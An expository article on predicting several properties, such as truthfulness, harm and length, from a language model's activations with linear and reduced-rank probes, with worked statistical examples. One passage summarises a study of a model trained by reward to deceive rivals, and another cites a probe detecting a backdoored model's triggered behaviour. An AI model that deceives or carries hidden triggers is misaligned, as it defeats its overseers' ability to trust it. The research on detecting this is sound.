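# Predicting several properties of an AI system from its internal activations

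## What it means to read several properties from one set of activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The activations carry a good deal of information about the text and about what the model is going to do with it. A very simple formula can often extract that information, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Much of the research takes one property at a time. But the same activations can be used to predict many properties at once, and then it matters whether predicting one property helps predict another, and whether two properties with different names are actually the same.

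### Activations and the linear probe

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a transformer's activations as a running sum. Each layer adds two vectors to the one it receives. Attention produces the first, which brings in information from other token positions, and a small network that works on each position separately produces the second. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, 3,584 in the model studied in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) and 8,192 in the one studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). Because attention draws on earlier positions, the vector at the last token of a reply can hold information about the whole exchange.

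A linear probe turns such a vector, h, into a single number:

score = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each entry of h by its own weight in w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b to get a score. Training changes only w and b, not the network. For a number such as reply length, the score is the prediction. For a yes/no property, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, which is how *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) predicts whether a model is about to answer "True" or "False". If we picture w as a direction, the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it, so changing the activation at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

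According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to the truthfulness of language models in 2023. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was not linear, however. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes it as a feedforward network with three hidden layers. One reason to use linear probes is that a more flexible probe can learn the task itself rather than reveal what the activations already encode. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) cites experiments in which non-linear probes memorised random labels more readily than linear ones.

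Suppose a user asks how to clean up a mercury spill, the model writes a 180-token reply, and a researcher saves the activation at the last token. From that one vector, she wants to predict whether the reply is truthful, whether it is harmful, and how long it is. Researchers have already used probes to make similar predictions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* includes truth probes on the last token of the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains linear probes at every token of a reply to predict whether the exchange as a whole is harmful. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small non-linear probes to predict a reply's length before its first token, and the predictions tracked the eventual length. That is harder than predicting length at the last token, when the model has already processed the whole reply.

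### Scores and test data

For yes/no targets, the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, there are 10,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the probe orders 9,000 of them correctly. Random scoring gives about 0.5. If the value is well below 0.5, the probe's scores still carry information about the target, because reversing their sign would put most pairs in the right order.

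AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still be unreliable once a threshold is set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent prompt set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

For numerical targets the measure is R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains:

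R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one that always gives the mean, and negative for anything worse than that. If three replies have 100, 200 and 300 tokens and the probe predicts 200, 400 and 600, the correlation is perfect but R² is −6. So correlation and R² can give quite different impressions of the same probe. Dong and colleagues report correlations, and when they moved their length probes to a new set of prompts, the correlations held up better than the accuracy did.

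All of these scores require held-out data, meaning examples not used for fitting. Dong and colleagues used 60% of their data for training, 20% for choosing the layer and probe size, and 20% for the final test. A random split catches memorisation, but the test examples still share their format and sources with the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. Dong and colleagues, for example, trained on one collection of maths problems and tested on another. Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes could fail even on simple negated statements, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites that criticism as a reason to rank transfer to new data above accuracy on familiar data.

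### Four ways to get several predictions

The simplest approach is to fit a separate probe for each target. The researcher with the mercury reply fits one weight vector w for truth, another for harm and a third for length, all on the same activations, and no probe affects the others. With the three weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W and the three biases in a vector b, all three probes can be written as Wh + b.

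A shared low-rank probe restricts W to a product A·B, where B condenses the activation to a few numbers and A computes every target's score from them. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression. Fifty separate probes on a vector of 4,096 entries have 204,800 weights, while a shared probe that uses five directions has 20,730. The labels of all fifty targets can help determine each of those five directions, but the probe can predict a target poorly if that target needs some other direction.

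In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) fit all the properties together and compute the share of a layer's variance that each one explains, given the others and the outcome the network was trained to predict. Probes work in the opposite direction, predicting properties from activations. The researchers object to separate probes partly because the score depends on which properties are correlated in the data, and partly because accuracy for one property can't be compared with R² for another, whereas shares of variance can be compared. They tested the method on image and brain-scan networks, not on language models.

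The remaining arrangement replaces the formula with a language model. In LatentQA, which Barez and colleagues describe, the developers collect activations, each with a question about it and the right answer, and fine-tune a model to predict the answer from the activation and the question. One such system can in principle cover any property that someone can put into words. Later versions, such as Activation Oracles, train on more varied data. These systems are less transparent than the formula because they have no single w to inspect.

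### Three meanings of "correlated"

People say that two targets are correlated when their labels vary together in the data, when their probes point in similar directions, or when their labels are wrong on the same examples. A toy activation with two entries, x and y, is enough to distinguish these three meanings.

Suppose two activations, x and y, are each +1 or −1 and are equal in 90% of replies. A reply is truthful when x is +1 and short when y is +1, and every reply is labeled correctly. The two labels are strongly correlated (0.8), but the best truth probe puts all its weight on x and the best length probe puts all its weight on y, so the two probe directions are perpendicular.

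However, the directions depend on how the probe is fitted. A popular shortcut subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones. On the same data, this gives directions of (2, 1.6) for truth and (1.6, 2) for length, which are almost the same, with a cosine of 0.98. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes this effect in image networks, where the vectors for "beard" and "mustache" point in similar directions because the two occur together in the photographs and each vector was fitted without regard to the other.

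Directions can also overlap when the labels are unrelated. For example, suppose a and b are the results of two independent fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and the activations are x = a and y = b − a. A probe for a has the weights (1, 0), and a probe for b has the weights (1, 1), since x + y = b. These directions are 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71, even though the coins are independent. Plain cosine is misleading here because it ignores how the entries of the activation vary together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. It is 0 for the coins and 0.8 in the previous example. In that paper's experiments, the weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a truth probe from one domain would perform in another (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for plain cosine).

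For shared errors, let x and y be independent again, with truth depending on x and harm on y, and suppose that a tired annotator misreads one reply in ten and gets both labels wrong. The labels stay uncorrelated, because flipping both leaves their agreement as it was, and the best directions stay at right angles. Only the mistakes coincide. (Numerical labels behave differently. If the same error is added to both, the labels themselves start to correlate unless the true values happen to offset it.)

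These effects occur together in real data. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of methods that detect false answers, found that wrong answers tend to be longer, which is an example of label co-occurrence. Length alone separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for another. The paper also examined a common labelling method that marks an answer as wrong when it shares too few words with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed that test, whether or not they were correct. In a sample of 200 answers with many disputed cases, human annotators confirmed only 40% of the errors that the word-overlap score had marked. Using the same score to label a second target would probably produce wrong labels on the same long answers.

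Miao and Ungar, cited in *Not One Belief* (2026), found that the directions for a model's accuracy and its stated confidence are nearly orthogonal, so they overlap very little, even though one would expect the two properties to be related.

### Outliers and spurious targets

"Outlier" also needs care, because it can refer to a coordinate or an example. An outlier coordinate is a position in the activation vector with values far larger than the rest. If one entry out of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, that entry accounts for more than 99% of the total variance, and any method that looks for high-variance directions will find it first. An outlier example is a single unusual reply. If a length probe is typically off by 50 tokens but misses by 9,800 on one very long reply, that reply contributes as much squared error as about 38,000 ordinary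 ones.

An outlier target is a property that does not fit with the rest of the set. For example, twenty targets for kinds of harmful content might all depend on a few shared directions. If reply length is added as the twenty-first and depends on none of those directions, it is an unrelated target, the simplest kind of outlier. A target can also be an outlier if it depends on one shared direction and one of its own. Unrelated targets are fairly easy to find. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), each probe on the middle layers of two small language models predicted its own concept almost perfectly but the other concepts only at chance.

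A spurious target is one that the probe only appears to predict. This can happen when the activations don't encode the target. With 4,096 weights and 1,000 training examples, a linear probe can normally fit any labels, even coin tosses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that spurious correlations can arise because activations have so many dimensions. Testing on held-out data exposes the problem, and control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones, measure how much a probe can memorise.

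The probe may instead be reading a confound, another property that occurs with the target in the data. Ordinary held-out data won't reveal this, because they contain the same confound. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation and passed a permutation test with p below 0.0002, but the format of the tasks explained the whole result. A simple adjustment can sometimes hint at whether a confound is present. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checked whether a confidence score was just tracking answer length by removing the effect of correctness from both. For the Llama model, the correlation with length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one question set, but on another it fell only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some dependence on length remained.

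*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) deliberately constructs an extreme case in which two properties share the same labels on some trials. A model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be detecting either. One such probe, from a model trained by reward to deceive rivals, scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The comparison is imperfect because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and they may be reading a retained copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright. Stronger evidence of the ambiguity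 comes from another model, in which two probes that were indistinguishable by held-out accuracy, both perfect on ally trials, scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

### Encoded is not the same as used

Even when a probe detects the intended property rather than a confound, it shows only that the activations encode the property, not that the model uses it. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its training doesn't depend on what later layers do with the information. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties from a model's activations by repeatedly fitting probes and projecting out the information the probes used. Some properties that probes could predict well mattered little to the model's own task. Nor does a low score show that the activations lack a property, because the probe may be too simple for the form in which the property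 is encoded.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct relies on with those that affect the model's answers. They broke the activations into a dictionary of 16,384 features and ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligns with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing the features that appeared on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar result from tracing which parts of a network feed the probe and which feed the output. Removing the parts that only the probe depended on changed no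 outputs in three of four settings and a quarter of them in the fourth.

Dong and colleagues' probes could predict a reply's length from the prompt, but the models themselves were much worse at estimating it when asked. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better.

Whether a model uses the direction a probe finds matters for some purposes and not others. An alarm only requires that the activations encode the property. Barez and colleagues cite a linear probe that detected the triggered behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC above 0.99, and it could serve as an alarm even if the model's own computation didn't use the direction it found. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing that direction needs to know whether the computation uses it, and only an intervention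 on the activations can show this.

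## When fitting several targets together improves prediction

With the most common linear methods, fitting probes for several targets at once gives exactly the same probes as fitting them one by one, however strongly the labels correlate. For example, labels for insults don't help a probe find threats in the activations, even if replies that contain insults also tend to contain threats. Joint fitting makes a difference only when something ties the weights of different targets together, and then it can make predictions better or worse.

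### Why ordinary least squares gains nothing

Suppose a researcher has n replies, p activation entries and q targets. She puts the activations in a table X with n rows and p columns and the labels in a table Y with n rows and q columns, and subtracts each column's mean so that the constants b drop out. The weights form a table W, which here has one column per target rather than one row. Least squares chooses the W that minimises the total squared error:

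‖Y − XW‖² = ‖y₁ − Xw₁‖² + ‖y₂ − Xw₂‖² + … + ‖y_q − Xw_q‖²

The double bars with the 2 stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. Each term on the right contains the labels of one target and the weights of one target, so minimising the sum means minimising each term separately. Setting the derivative of term j to zero gives XᵀXw_j = Xᵀy_j, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Solving this for every column gives

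Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Column j of Ŵ is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ times column j of Y, so the researcher could replace all her harm labels with random numbers without changing the truth probe.

The formula needs at least as many examples as activation entries, and many probing datasets are smaller than that. Ridge regression removes this requirement by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. That sum also splits by target, so with a fixed common λ the solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and each column of the solution still depends only on its own labels. The same is true of logistic probes, because each target's loss involves only its own weights. However, if the researcher picks the λ that predicts all the targets best on average, the harm labels have a small effect on the truth probe through the choice of λ.

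Correlated label errors seem to give a reason to fit several targets together. If the annotator was tired when she reached reply 17, an odd harm label on that reply is a reason to distrust its truth label as well. Zellner (1962) proposed fitting equations with correlated errors jointly by generalised least squares, which weights the errors by the inverse of their covariance matrix Σ. The textbook chapter *Systems of Regression Equations* credits him with the name "seemingly unrelated" for equations linked only by correlated errors. Dufour (2008) describes the joint estimator as more efficient, in general, than least squares on each equation.

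But the general result has an exception, and several probes on the same activations fall under it. When every equation has the same regressors, the joint estimator reduces to separate least squares. Pollock, in *Seemingly Unrelated Regressions*, shows this in three lines of algebra. The formula for the stacked equations contains Σ⁻¹ twice, once inside an inverse, and the two cancel:

(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ⁻¹ ⊗ Xᵀ) = I ⊗ (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

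The symbol ⊗ builds a large matrix from scaled copies of a smaller one, so the right-hand side applies the ordinary formula to each target separately. Intuitively, a truth probe goes wrong because some of the noise in its labels happens to look like a linear function of the activations. The harm probe's residuals can't be used to identify that part of the noise, because least squares makes residuals uncorrelated with every activation entry.

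The cancellation fails if the regressors differ. They differ when the truth probe uses activations from layer 20 and the harm probe uses activations from layer 30, or when some replies have a harm label but no truth label. Zellner's method can then improve on fitting the probes separately.

*Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (Greenberg and Avron, 2025) calls it clearly sub-optimal to ignore probable correlations between the targets. That is true only if some further assumption about the weights lets the method use those correlations. For probes, the usual assumption is that the targets depend on a small number of activation directions.

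### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression builds this assumption into the fit. Greenberg and Avron trace the method to Anderson and the name to Izenman, whose paper appeared in 1975. It minimises the same squared error under a limit on the rank of W:

minimise ‖Y − XW‖² subject to rank(W) ≤ r

A matrix W of rank r factors as W = UVᵀ, where U holds the r shared activation directions and V holds each target's weights on them. The two factors have r(p + q) entries, but r² of these are redundant, because multiplying U by any invertible r × r matrix and undoing it in V leaves W unchanged. W therefore has r(p + q − r) free parameters. The earlier shared probe, with fifty targets and five directions, has 20,705 free parameters, slightly fewer than its 20,730 weights.

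Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, give the exact solution in three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary least-squares weights Ŵ.
2. Compute the fitted values Ŷ = XŴ, and take the r eigenvectors of ŶᵀŶ with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix V_r. These are the combinations of targets along which the fitted values vary most.
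3. Project the weights onto those combinations: Ŵ_r = ŴV_rV_rᵀ.

The procedure works because the least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with anything that a linear formula can compute from X. The error of any candidate W therefore splits into two parts:

‖Y − XW‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XW‖²

The first part doesn't depend on W. The second is smallest when XW is the best rank-r approximation to Ŷ, and projecting Ŷ onto its top r principal components gives that approximation. Multiplying by V_rV_rᵀ mixes the columns of Ŵ, so each final probe is a weighted combination of all the separate ones. The harm labels first influence the truth probe at this step.

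Wu and Pillow show that fitting separate probes, stacking their weights and keeping the leading directions of the stack can pick the wrong direction. In their example, two input directions feed the outputs. The first has weights twice as long, but the inputs have nine times as much variance along the second. The variance a direction explains is its squared weight times its input variance, so the first and second directions explain variance in a ratio of 4 to 9. Reduced-rank regression therefore keeps the second direction, while stacking separate probes keeps the first. The two methods agree when the inputs have equal variance in every direction, as they do after whitening.

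With a rank limit, the noise covariance Σ no longer cancels, so correlated label noise affects the fit. Wu and Pillow describe a version that alternates between fitting the weights and re-estimating Σ from the residuals, usually for one to ten rounds. In simulations with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and two true directions, its advantage grew as they increased the noise along one output. When they predicted 37 neurons from 111 in a recording from monkey visual cortex, it helped only above rank 3, and less than a ridge penalty did.

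In the same recording, the best rank depended on the fitting method. Plain reduced-rank regression predicted held-out activity best at rank 4, while the ridge version kept improving up to rank 7, presumably because the penalty let it use weaker directions without overfitting. So a low best rank may mean that the targets share few directions, or only that the data are too noisy to estimate more.

Wu and Pillow's ridge formula is slightly wrong. It uses the eigenvectors of ŴᵀXᵀXŴ, where Ŵ is the matrix of ridge weights, but the exact minimiser uses those of Ŵᵀ(XᵀX + λI)Ŵ. Greenberg and Avron describe a procedure from Mukherjee and Zhu that gives the same exact solution: append the rows of √λ·I to the activations and an equal number of rows of zeros to the labels, then run the ordinary method.

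### Shared signal and shared noise

To see how much joint fitting can gain, suppose there are n = 5,000 replies and the activations have 1,000 entries, all uncorrelated and with variance 1, so XᵀX = nI. Ten targets all depend on the activations through the same weight vector w, which has length 1, and each label also contains noise with variance 1. Ten people rating the same replies for harmfulness would produce data roughly like this.

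A probe fitted to one target alone estimates the weights as w + Xᵀε/n, where ε is the noise in that target's labels. Each of the 1,000 weights then has an error variance of 1/5,000, so the squared errors add up to 0.2. Because the activations have unit variance in every direction, the weight errors also add 0.2 to the squared error on new replies, beyond the noise variance of 1 that no probe can remove. The probe therefore reaches an R² of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the true weights.

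A researcher who knows that the ten targets share their weights can average the ten probes. If the noise of any two targets has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the squared error by (1 + 9ρ)/10. For comparison, separate fitting gives an error of 0.20 and an R² of 0.40 in every row of this table:

| Correlation of the label noise, ρ | Correlation of the labels | Squared error of the averaged probe | R² on new replies |
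|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.400 |

If the noise in the labels is independent across targets, fitting ten targets together helps as much as collecting ten times as many replies. When ρ = 1, the noise is perfectly correlated, so the ten columns of labels are copies of one another and averaging them doesn't help. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of targets would only bring the error down to 0.10.

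The table's second column shows that the labels correlate most strongly in the case where joint fitting doesn't help. This makes label correlation hard to use for deciding which targets to combine. Labels can correlate strongly because they share signal or because mistakes in one were copied to another, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Having a second annotator relabel some of the replies would help, since her mistakes are less likely to match the first annotator's.

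Real labelling mistakes can be worse than those in the example, which were unrelated to the activations. If a grading method marks long answers as wrong, as the word-overlap score in *The Illusion of Progress* did, its mistakes depend on answer length, which the activations may well encode. A probe trained on ten targets labelled this way would learn the same bias from all of them, and neither averaging nor more data would remove it.

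In practice, the researcher doesn't know that the weights are equal, so a rank-one probe has to learn how strongly each target depends on the common direction. This adds little error, because the probe has only 1,009 free parameters instead of 10,000. With independent noise, its squared error is still about 0.02 per target. The probe can also learn negative weights, so a "harmless" target is as useful as a "harmful" one.

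The gain from joint fitting depends heavily on the amount of data. With 500,000 replies instead of 5,000, a separate probe has a squared error of 0.002 and the averaged probe has an error of 0.0002. Both errors are negligible next to the label noise, so joint fitting has little left to improve.

### Sharing only part of the weights

Most targets won't share a direction exactly. Suppose each target's weights consist of the common w plus a private part of squared length δ, with all the private parts at right angles to one another and the label noise independent. The averaged probe then has an error of 0.02 + 0.9δ, because it misses most of each target's private part. This is lower than the separate probe's error of 0.2 only when δ is below 0.2. That threshold equals the separate probe's estimation error, p/n in this example, so with more labels, the targets must be more similar for averaging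 to help.

Moving each separate probe partway towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, can give a lower error than either full averaging or no averaging. At δ = 0.2, moving halfway gives an error of 0.11, whereas full averaging and no averaging both give 0.2. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a penalty by Evgeniou and colleagues (2005) that has this kind of effect. The penalty grows with the size of the targets' weight vectors and with their spread.

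Breiman and Friedman (1997) worked out a more flexible form of shrinkage, which they named "curds and whey". It doesn't assume that the targets resemble their average. The method looks for combinations of targets that correlate as strongly as possible with some combination of activations, a technique called canonical correlation analysis. It then takes the least-squares predictions, multiplies each combination by its own factor, and converts the results back into predictions for the original targets. In the idealised version, the factor for a combination with correlation c is

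d = c² / (c² + (p/n)(1 − c²))

With p/n = 0.2, a combination of targets that the activations predict very well (c² = 0.9) keeps 98% of its predicted variation around the mean, while one that they barely predict (c² = 0.05) keeps 21%. As n grows, all the factors approach 1 and the method becomes separate least squares. Reduced-rank regression is more abrupt, because it either keeps a combination whole or drops it. The correlations have to be estimated from data, and estimates from the training data are too high. With p/n = 0.2, a target of pure noise still gets an R² of about 0.2 on the examples used for fitting. Breiman and Friedman therefore used forms of cross-validation to set the factors.

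Partial least squares (PLS), which Greenberg and Avron mention as an alternative to reduced-rank regression, also uses all the targets to extract a few directions. It first finds the unit-length weights u on the activations and v on the targets that maximize the covariance between Xu and Yv. These weights are the leading singular vectors of XᵀY. PLS then subtracts from X the part that the score Xu predicts and repeats the search on the remainder. After k rounds, it regresses the targets on the k scores.

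Covariance is correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so PLS favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. This makes it stable when there are fewer examples than activation entries, because it never inverts XᵀX. However, an outlier entry can dominate the first direction. Reduced-rank regression without a penalty doesn't have this problem, since rescaling an activation entry doesn't change the predictions. When the activations have equal variance in every direction, the first PLS direction and the first reduced-rank direction are the same.

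### How an unrelated target does harm

When rank is limited, keeping a direction that helps predict some targets can mean dropping one that helps predict others. For example, least squares might give identical fitted values, with variance 1, for three harm targets such as insults, threats and slurs. A fourth target, reply length, is unrelated to them and has a fitted variance of 4. The covariance matrix of the fitted values then has a 3-by-3 block of ones for the harm targets and a single 4 for length. The block's only nonzero eigenvalue is 3.

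A rank-one probe keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which here predicts length. It therefore predicts the mean for all three harm targets, even though the activations encode them and separate probes would have found them. This is the best choice under the method's objective because it explains 4 units of variance instead of 3.

Now suppose the researcher records length in units twice as large. The fitted variance of length drops from 4 to 1, so the eigenvalue of 3 is now the largest. The probe then predicts harm and gives only the mean for length, even though the replies and activations haven't changed. The imbalance can be far bigger in real data. If reply length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, its variance is 10,000, while a yes/no label coded as 0 and 1 never has a variance above 0.25.

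Scaling every target to unit variance removes the dependence on units, but easily predicted targets still take priority over harder ones, because the fitted variance of a scaled target is its R² on the training data. Three identical targets with an R² of 0.3 each have a combined eigenvalue of 0.9, so they rank below one unrelated target with an R² of 0.95. Length is probably easier to predict than most properties that a safety researcher cares about.

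Allowing a second direction resolves the conflict. With 1,000 activation entries and four targets, this raises the number of free parameters from 1,003 to 2,004, compared with 4,000 for separate probes. Cross-validation can choose the rank, but it should measure the error on each target separately, because the average error may be acceptable even when the model has lost all ability to predict one target.

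*An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* calls this kind of damage by its standard name, negative transfer, and suggests clustering targets when some of them may be unrelated. Robust estimators also allow an outlier target to have its own weights. Greenberg and Avron point out another case where a low-rank assumption is wrong. If every example belongs to exactly one of several classes and each class has its own yes/no label, the label vectors don't lie in a low-dimensional space as long as all the classes occur. The strong dependence among ten mutually exclusive topics therefore doesn't make them suitable for a rank-two probe.

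### When knowing that targets are unrelated helps

The harm in the example came from making unrelated targets share a direction. *Exploiting Unrelated Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Romera Paredes, Argyriou and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that gives unrelated groups of tasks separate low-dimensional representations. One group contains the principal tasks, which are the ones to be predicted, and the other contains auxiliary tasks known in advance to be unrelated to them. A penalty pushes the two representations towards being orthogonal. The paper reports significant improvements over standard multi-task methods on synthetic and real data, and attributes them to screening out quirks of the data distribution.

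Suppose the harmful replies in a small training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones. A harm probe trained on them might then put some of its weight on the direction that encodes length. The length labels make it possible to locate that direction accurately. Forcing the harm probe to be perpendicular to it might remove the misplaced weight, so that the probe no longer scores a long harmless reply as harmful.

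How much this helps depends on how the error is spread across directions. In the earlier example with 1,000 activation entries, the error of 0.2 was spread evenly, so ruling out one direction would reduce it only to 0.1998, and ruling out 300 would reduce it to 0.14. A single unrelated target helps much more when it is accidentally correlated with the principal target in the training data, because a large part of the error then lies along one direction. Someone has to know that the correlation is accidental, since the two targets do go together in the training labels.

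Orthogonality is also an imperfect proxy for being unrelated. In the earlier example of two independent coins, with activations x = a and y = b − a, a probe for b that had to be perpendicular to the probe for a could use only y. The constraint would lower its R² from 1 to 0.5 without any benefit. The constraint is safer on whitened activations, where two directions are perpendicular exactly when their scores are uncorrelated.

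*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) uses a less rigid arrangement for language models. Its structural probes recover features of a sentence, such as its grammatical tree, from distances between activations. All objectives share one trained rotation of the activation space, and each objective has its own trained vector that scales the rotated coordinates. An optional penalty pushes many of the scales to zero, so that each objective relies on a few coordinates. Related objectives can then share coordinates while unrelated ones use different ones, without anyone specifying beforehand which objectives are related.

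### Predicting brain responses from language-model activations

Neuroscientists have used reduced-rank regression on language-model activations with far more targets than most probing studies have. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used brain recordings of people listening to speech. They gave the transcripts to language models and predicted the brain's response to each word from the model's activations for that word. Each electrode or brain location is a target, and these targets could be expected to share directions because they all respond to the same words.

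The experiments used three datasets. In the first, nine people with electrodes in contact with the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast. In the second, three people with implanted electrodes watched the film *Cars 2*, which contains about 8,000 spoken words. In the third, eight people listened to stories while their brains were scanned with fMRI. Excluding sites that no model predicted better than chance left 1,200 electrodes in the podcast data, 439 in the film data and 618,587 small volumes of brain tissue in the scans. Each electrode's response at each time lag around a word counted as a separate target.

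Paris and Finn took activations from five layers each of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, plus a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. For each layer, they fitted ridge regressions from the full activations to all the targets. They took the leading components of the fitted responses, found the activation directions behind them, and kept the top k. They then projected the activations onto those k directions, fitted new ridge regressions, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data. For comparison, they did the same with the top k principal components of the activations, which are computed without the brain data.

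To decide how many directions were enough, Paris and Finn looked at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of accuracy across the targets and took the smallest number of directions at which all five reached 99% of their best values. This keeps a good average from hiding a group of neglected targets, though it may not catch a single one. The number averaged 20 in the podcast data and was in the tens in all three datasets, which they put at 1% to 3% of the activation dimensions. Using principal components instead generally required hundreds of directions.

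The low-rank probes often did better than ridge regressions on the full activations. Ridge regression essentially fits a separate probe for each target, so this is a fair test of whether fitting the brain responses together improves prediction. The principal components brought no such improvement, which suggests that the gain came from using all the targets to choose the directions and not simply from using fewer directions.

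Predictions can reach 99% of their best value and still be poor. Paris and Finn chose their brain sites liberally and note that accuracy varied widely between them. They excluded a percentile from the calculation only if its best correlation was 0.005 or lower, which is very close to noise. Without that cut-off, the required rank rose by about 1,000 for some layers, because curves with almost no signal can peak at any rank.

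The directions carried over to new people. Paris and Finn learned them from all participants but one, then fitted only the final regression on the person left out. In the podcast and scan data, this took about as many directions as when they were learned from that person's own responses. The gap was larger in the film data. The directions transferred less well between datasets, but still better than principal components. Independent noise in one person's recordings can't produce a direction that works for another person, so these tests are the best evidence in the study that the targets share signal. They don't rule out a confound in the speech itself. For example, the volume of a word was easier to predict from the brain-derived directions than from the same number of principal components, even though the models had seen only a transcript. Paris and Finn attribute this to the directions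 picking up features of the text that go along with volume.

It is less clear why the number of directions is so small. Paris and Finn suggest that the recordings may be too coarse to contain more signal, or that the models may lack part of what the brain represents. Noise alone can also hold the number down. In Wu and Pillow's data, the rank rose from 4 to 7 when they added a ridge penalty. The ranks were low for all the models, apparently including the one with random weights, so they aren't evidence of something the language models learned.

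## Statistical results on targets that do not fit with the rest

The targets in Paris and Finn's study had an obvious reason to share directions, since every brain site was responding to the same words. Properties that a researcher picks by hand may not share directions. Most might be kinds of harm, with two or three that have little to do with harm, and she may not know in advance which ones. For linear models, statisticians have worked out how much a shared fit can still help in this situation, and how to limit the damage if sharing is a mistake.

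### The contamination model

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, consider q targets, each with n examples and p inputs. For most targets, the label is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the weight vector lies in or near a shared r-dimensional subspace. The remaining fraction s of targets are outliers. Their data can follow any distribution, even one designed by an adversary, and the researcher doesn't know which targets they are.

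"Near" means that each ordinary target can have its own subspace, slightly tilted from the common one. The tilt g is the sine of the largest angle between any of these subspaces and the common one, so g = 0.1 allows a tilt of about 6 degrees. Together, the ordinary targets must also use all r shared directions, because a direction that hardly any target uses is impossible to learn.

A natural way to find the common subspace is to stack the weight vectors of separate probes in a matrix and keep its leading singular vectors, the directions that account for the most squared length. One outlier target with a long enough weight vector can displace a direction needed to predict the ordinary targets, as reply length did in the earlier example with three harm targets.

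Shortening the outlier's vector before stacking would solve that problem, but it doesn't help when several outliers point in the same direction. If fifty targets have vectors of length 1, nine of them might be outliers along a single direction. If the other 41 are spread evenly over five shared directions, they contribute 8.2 to each, so the outliers' direction ranks first with 9. A probe limited to five directions then has to drop one that the ordinary targets need. Fewer outliers are enough to cause this when there are more shared directions.

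### Fitting with a safeguard

Tian and colleagues' spectral method combines the shortening step with a safeguard for when it fails:

1. Fit a separate least-squares probe for every target.
2. Choose an upper limit on the share of outliers, such as 5%. Find the length that 95% of the weight vectors don't exceed, and shorten the longer ones to that length.
3. Stack the vectors, keep the r leading directions, and refit every target using only those directions.
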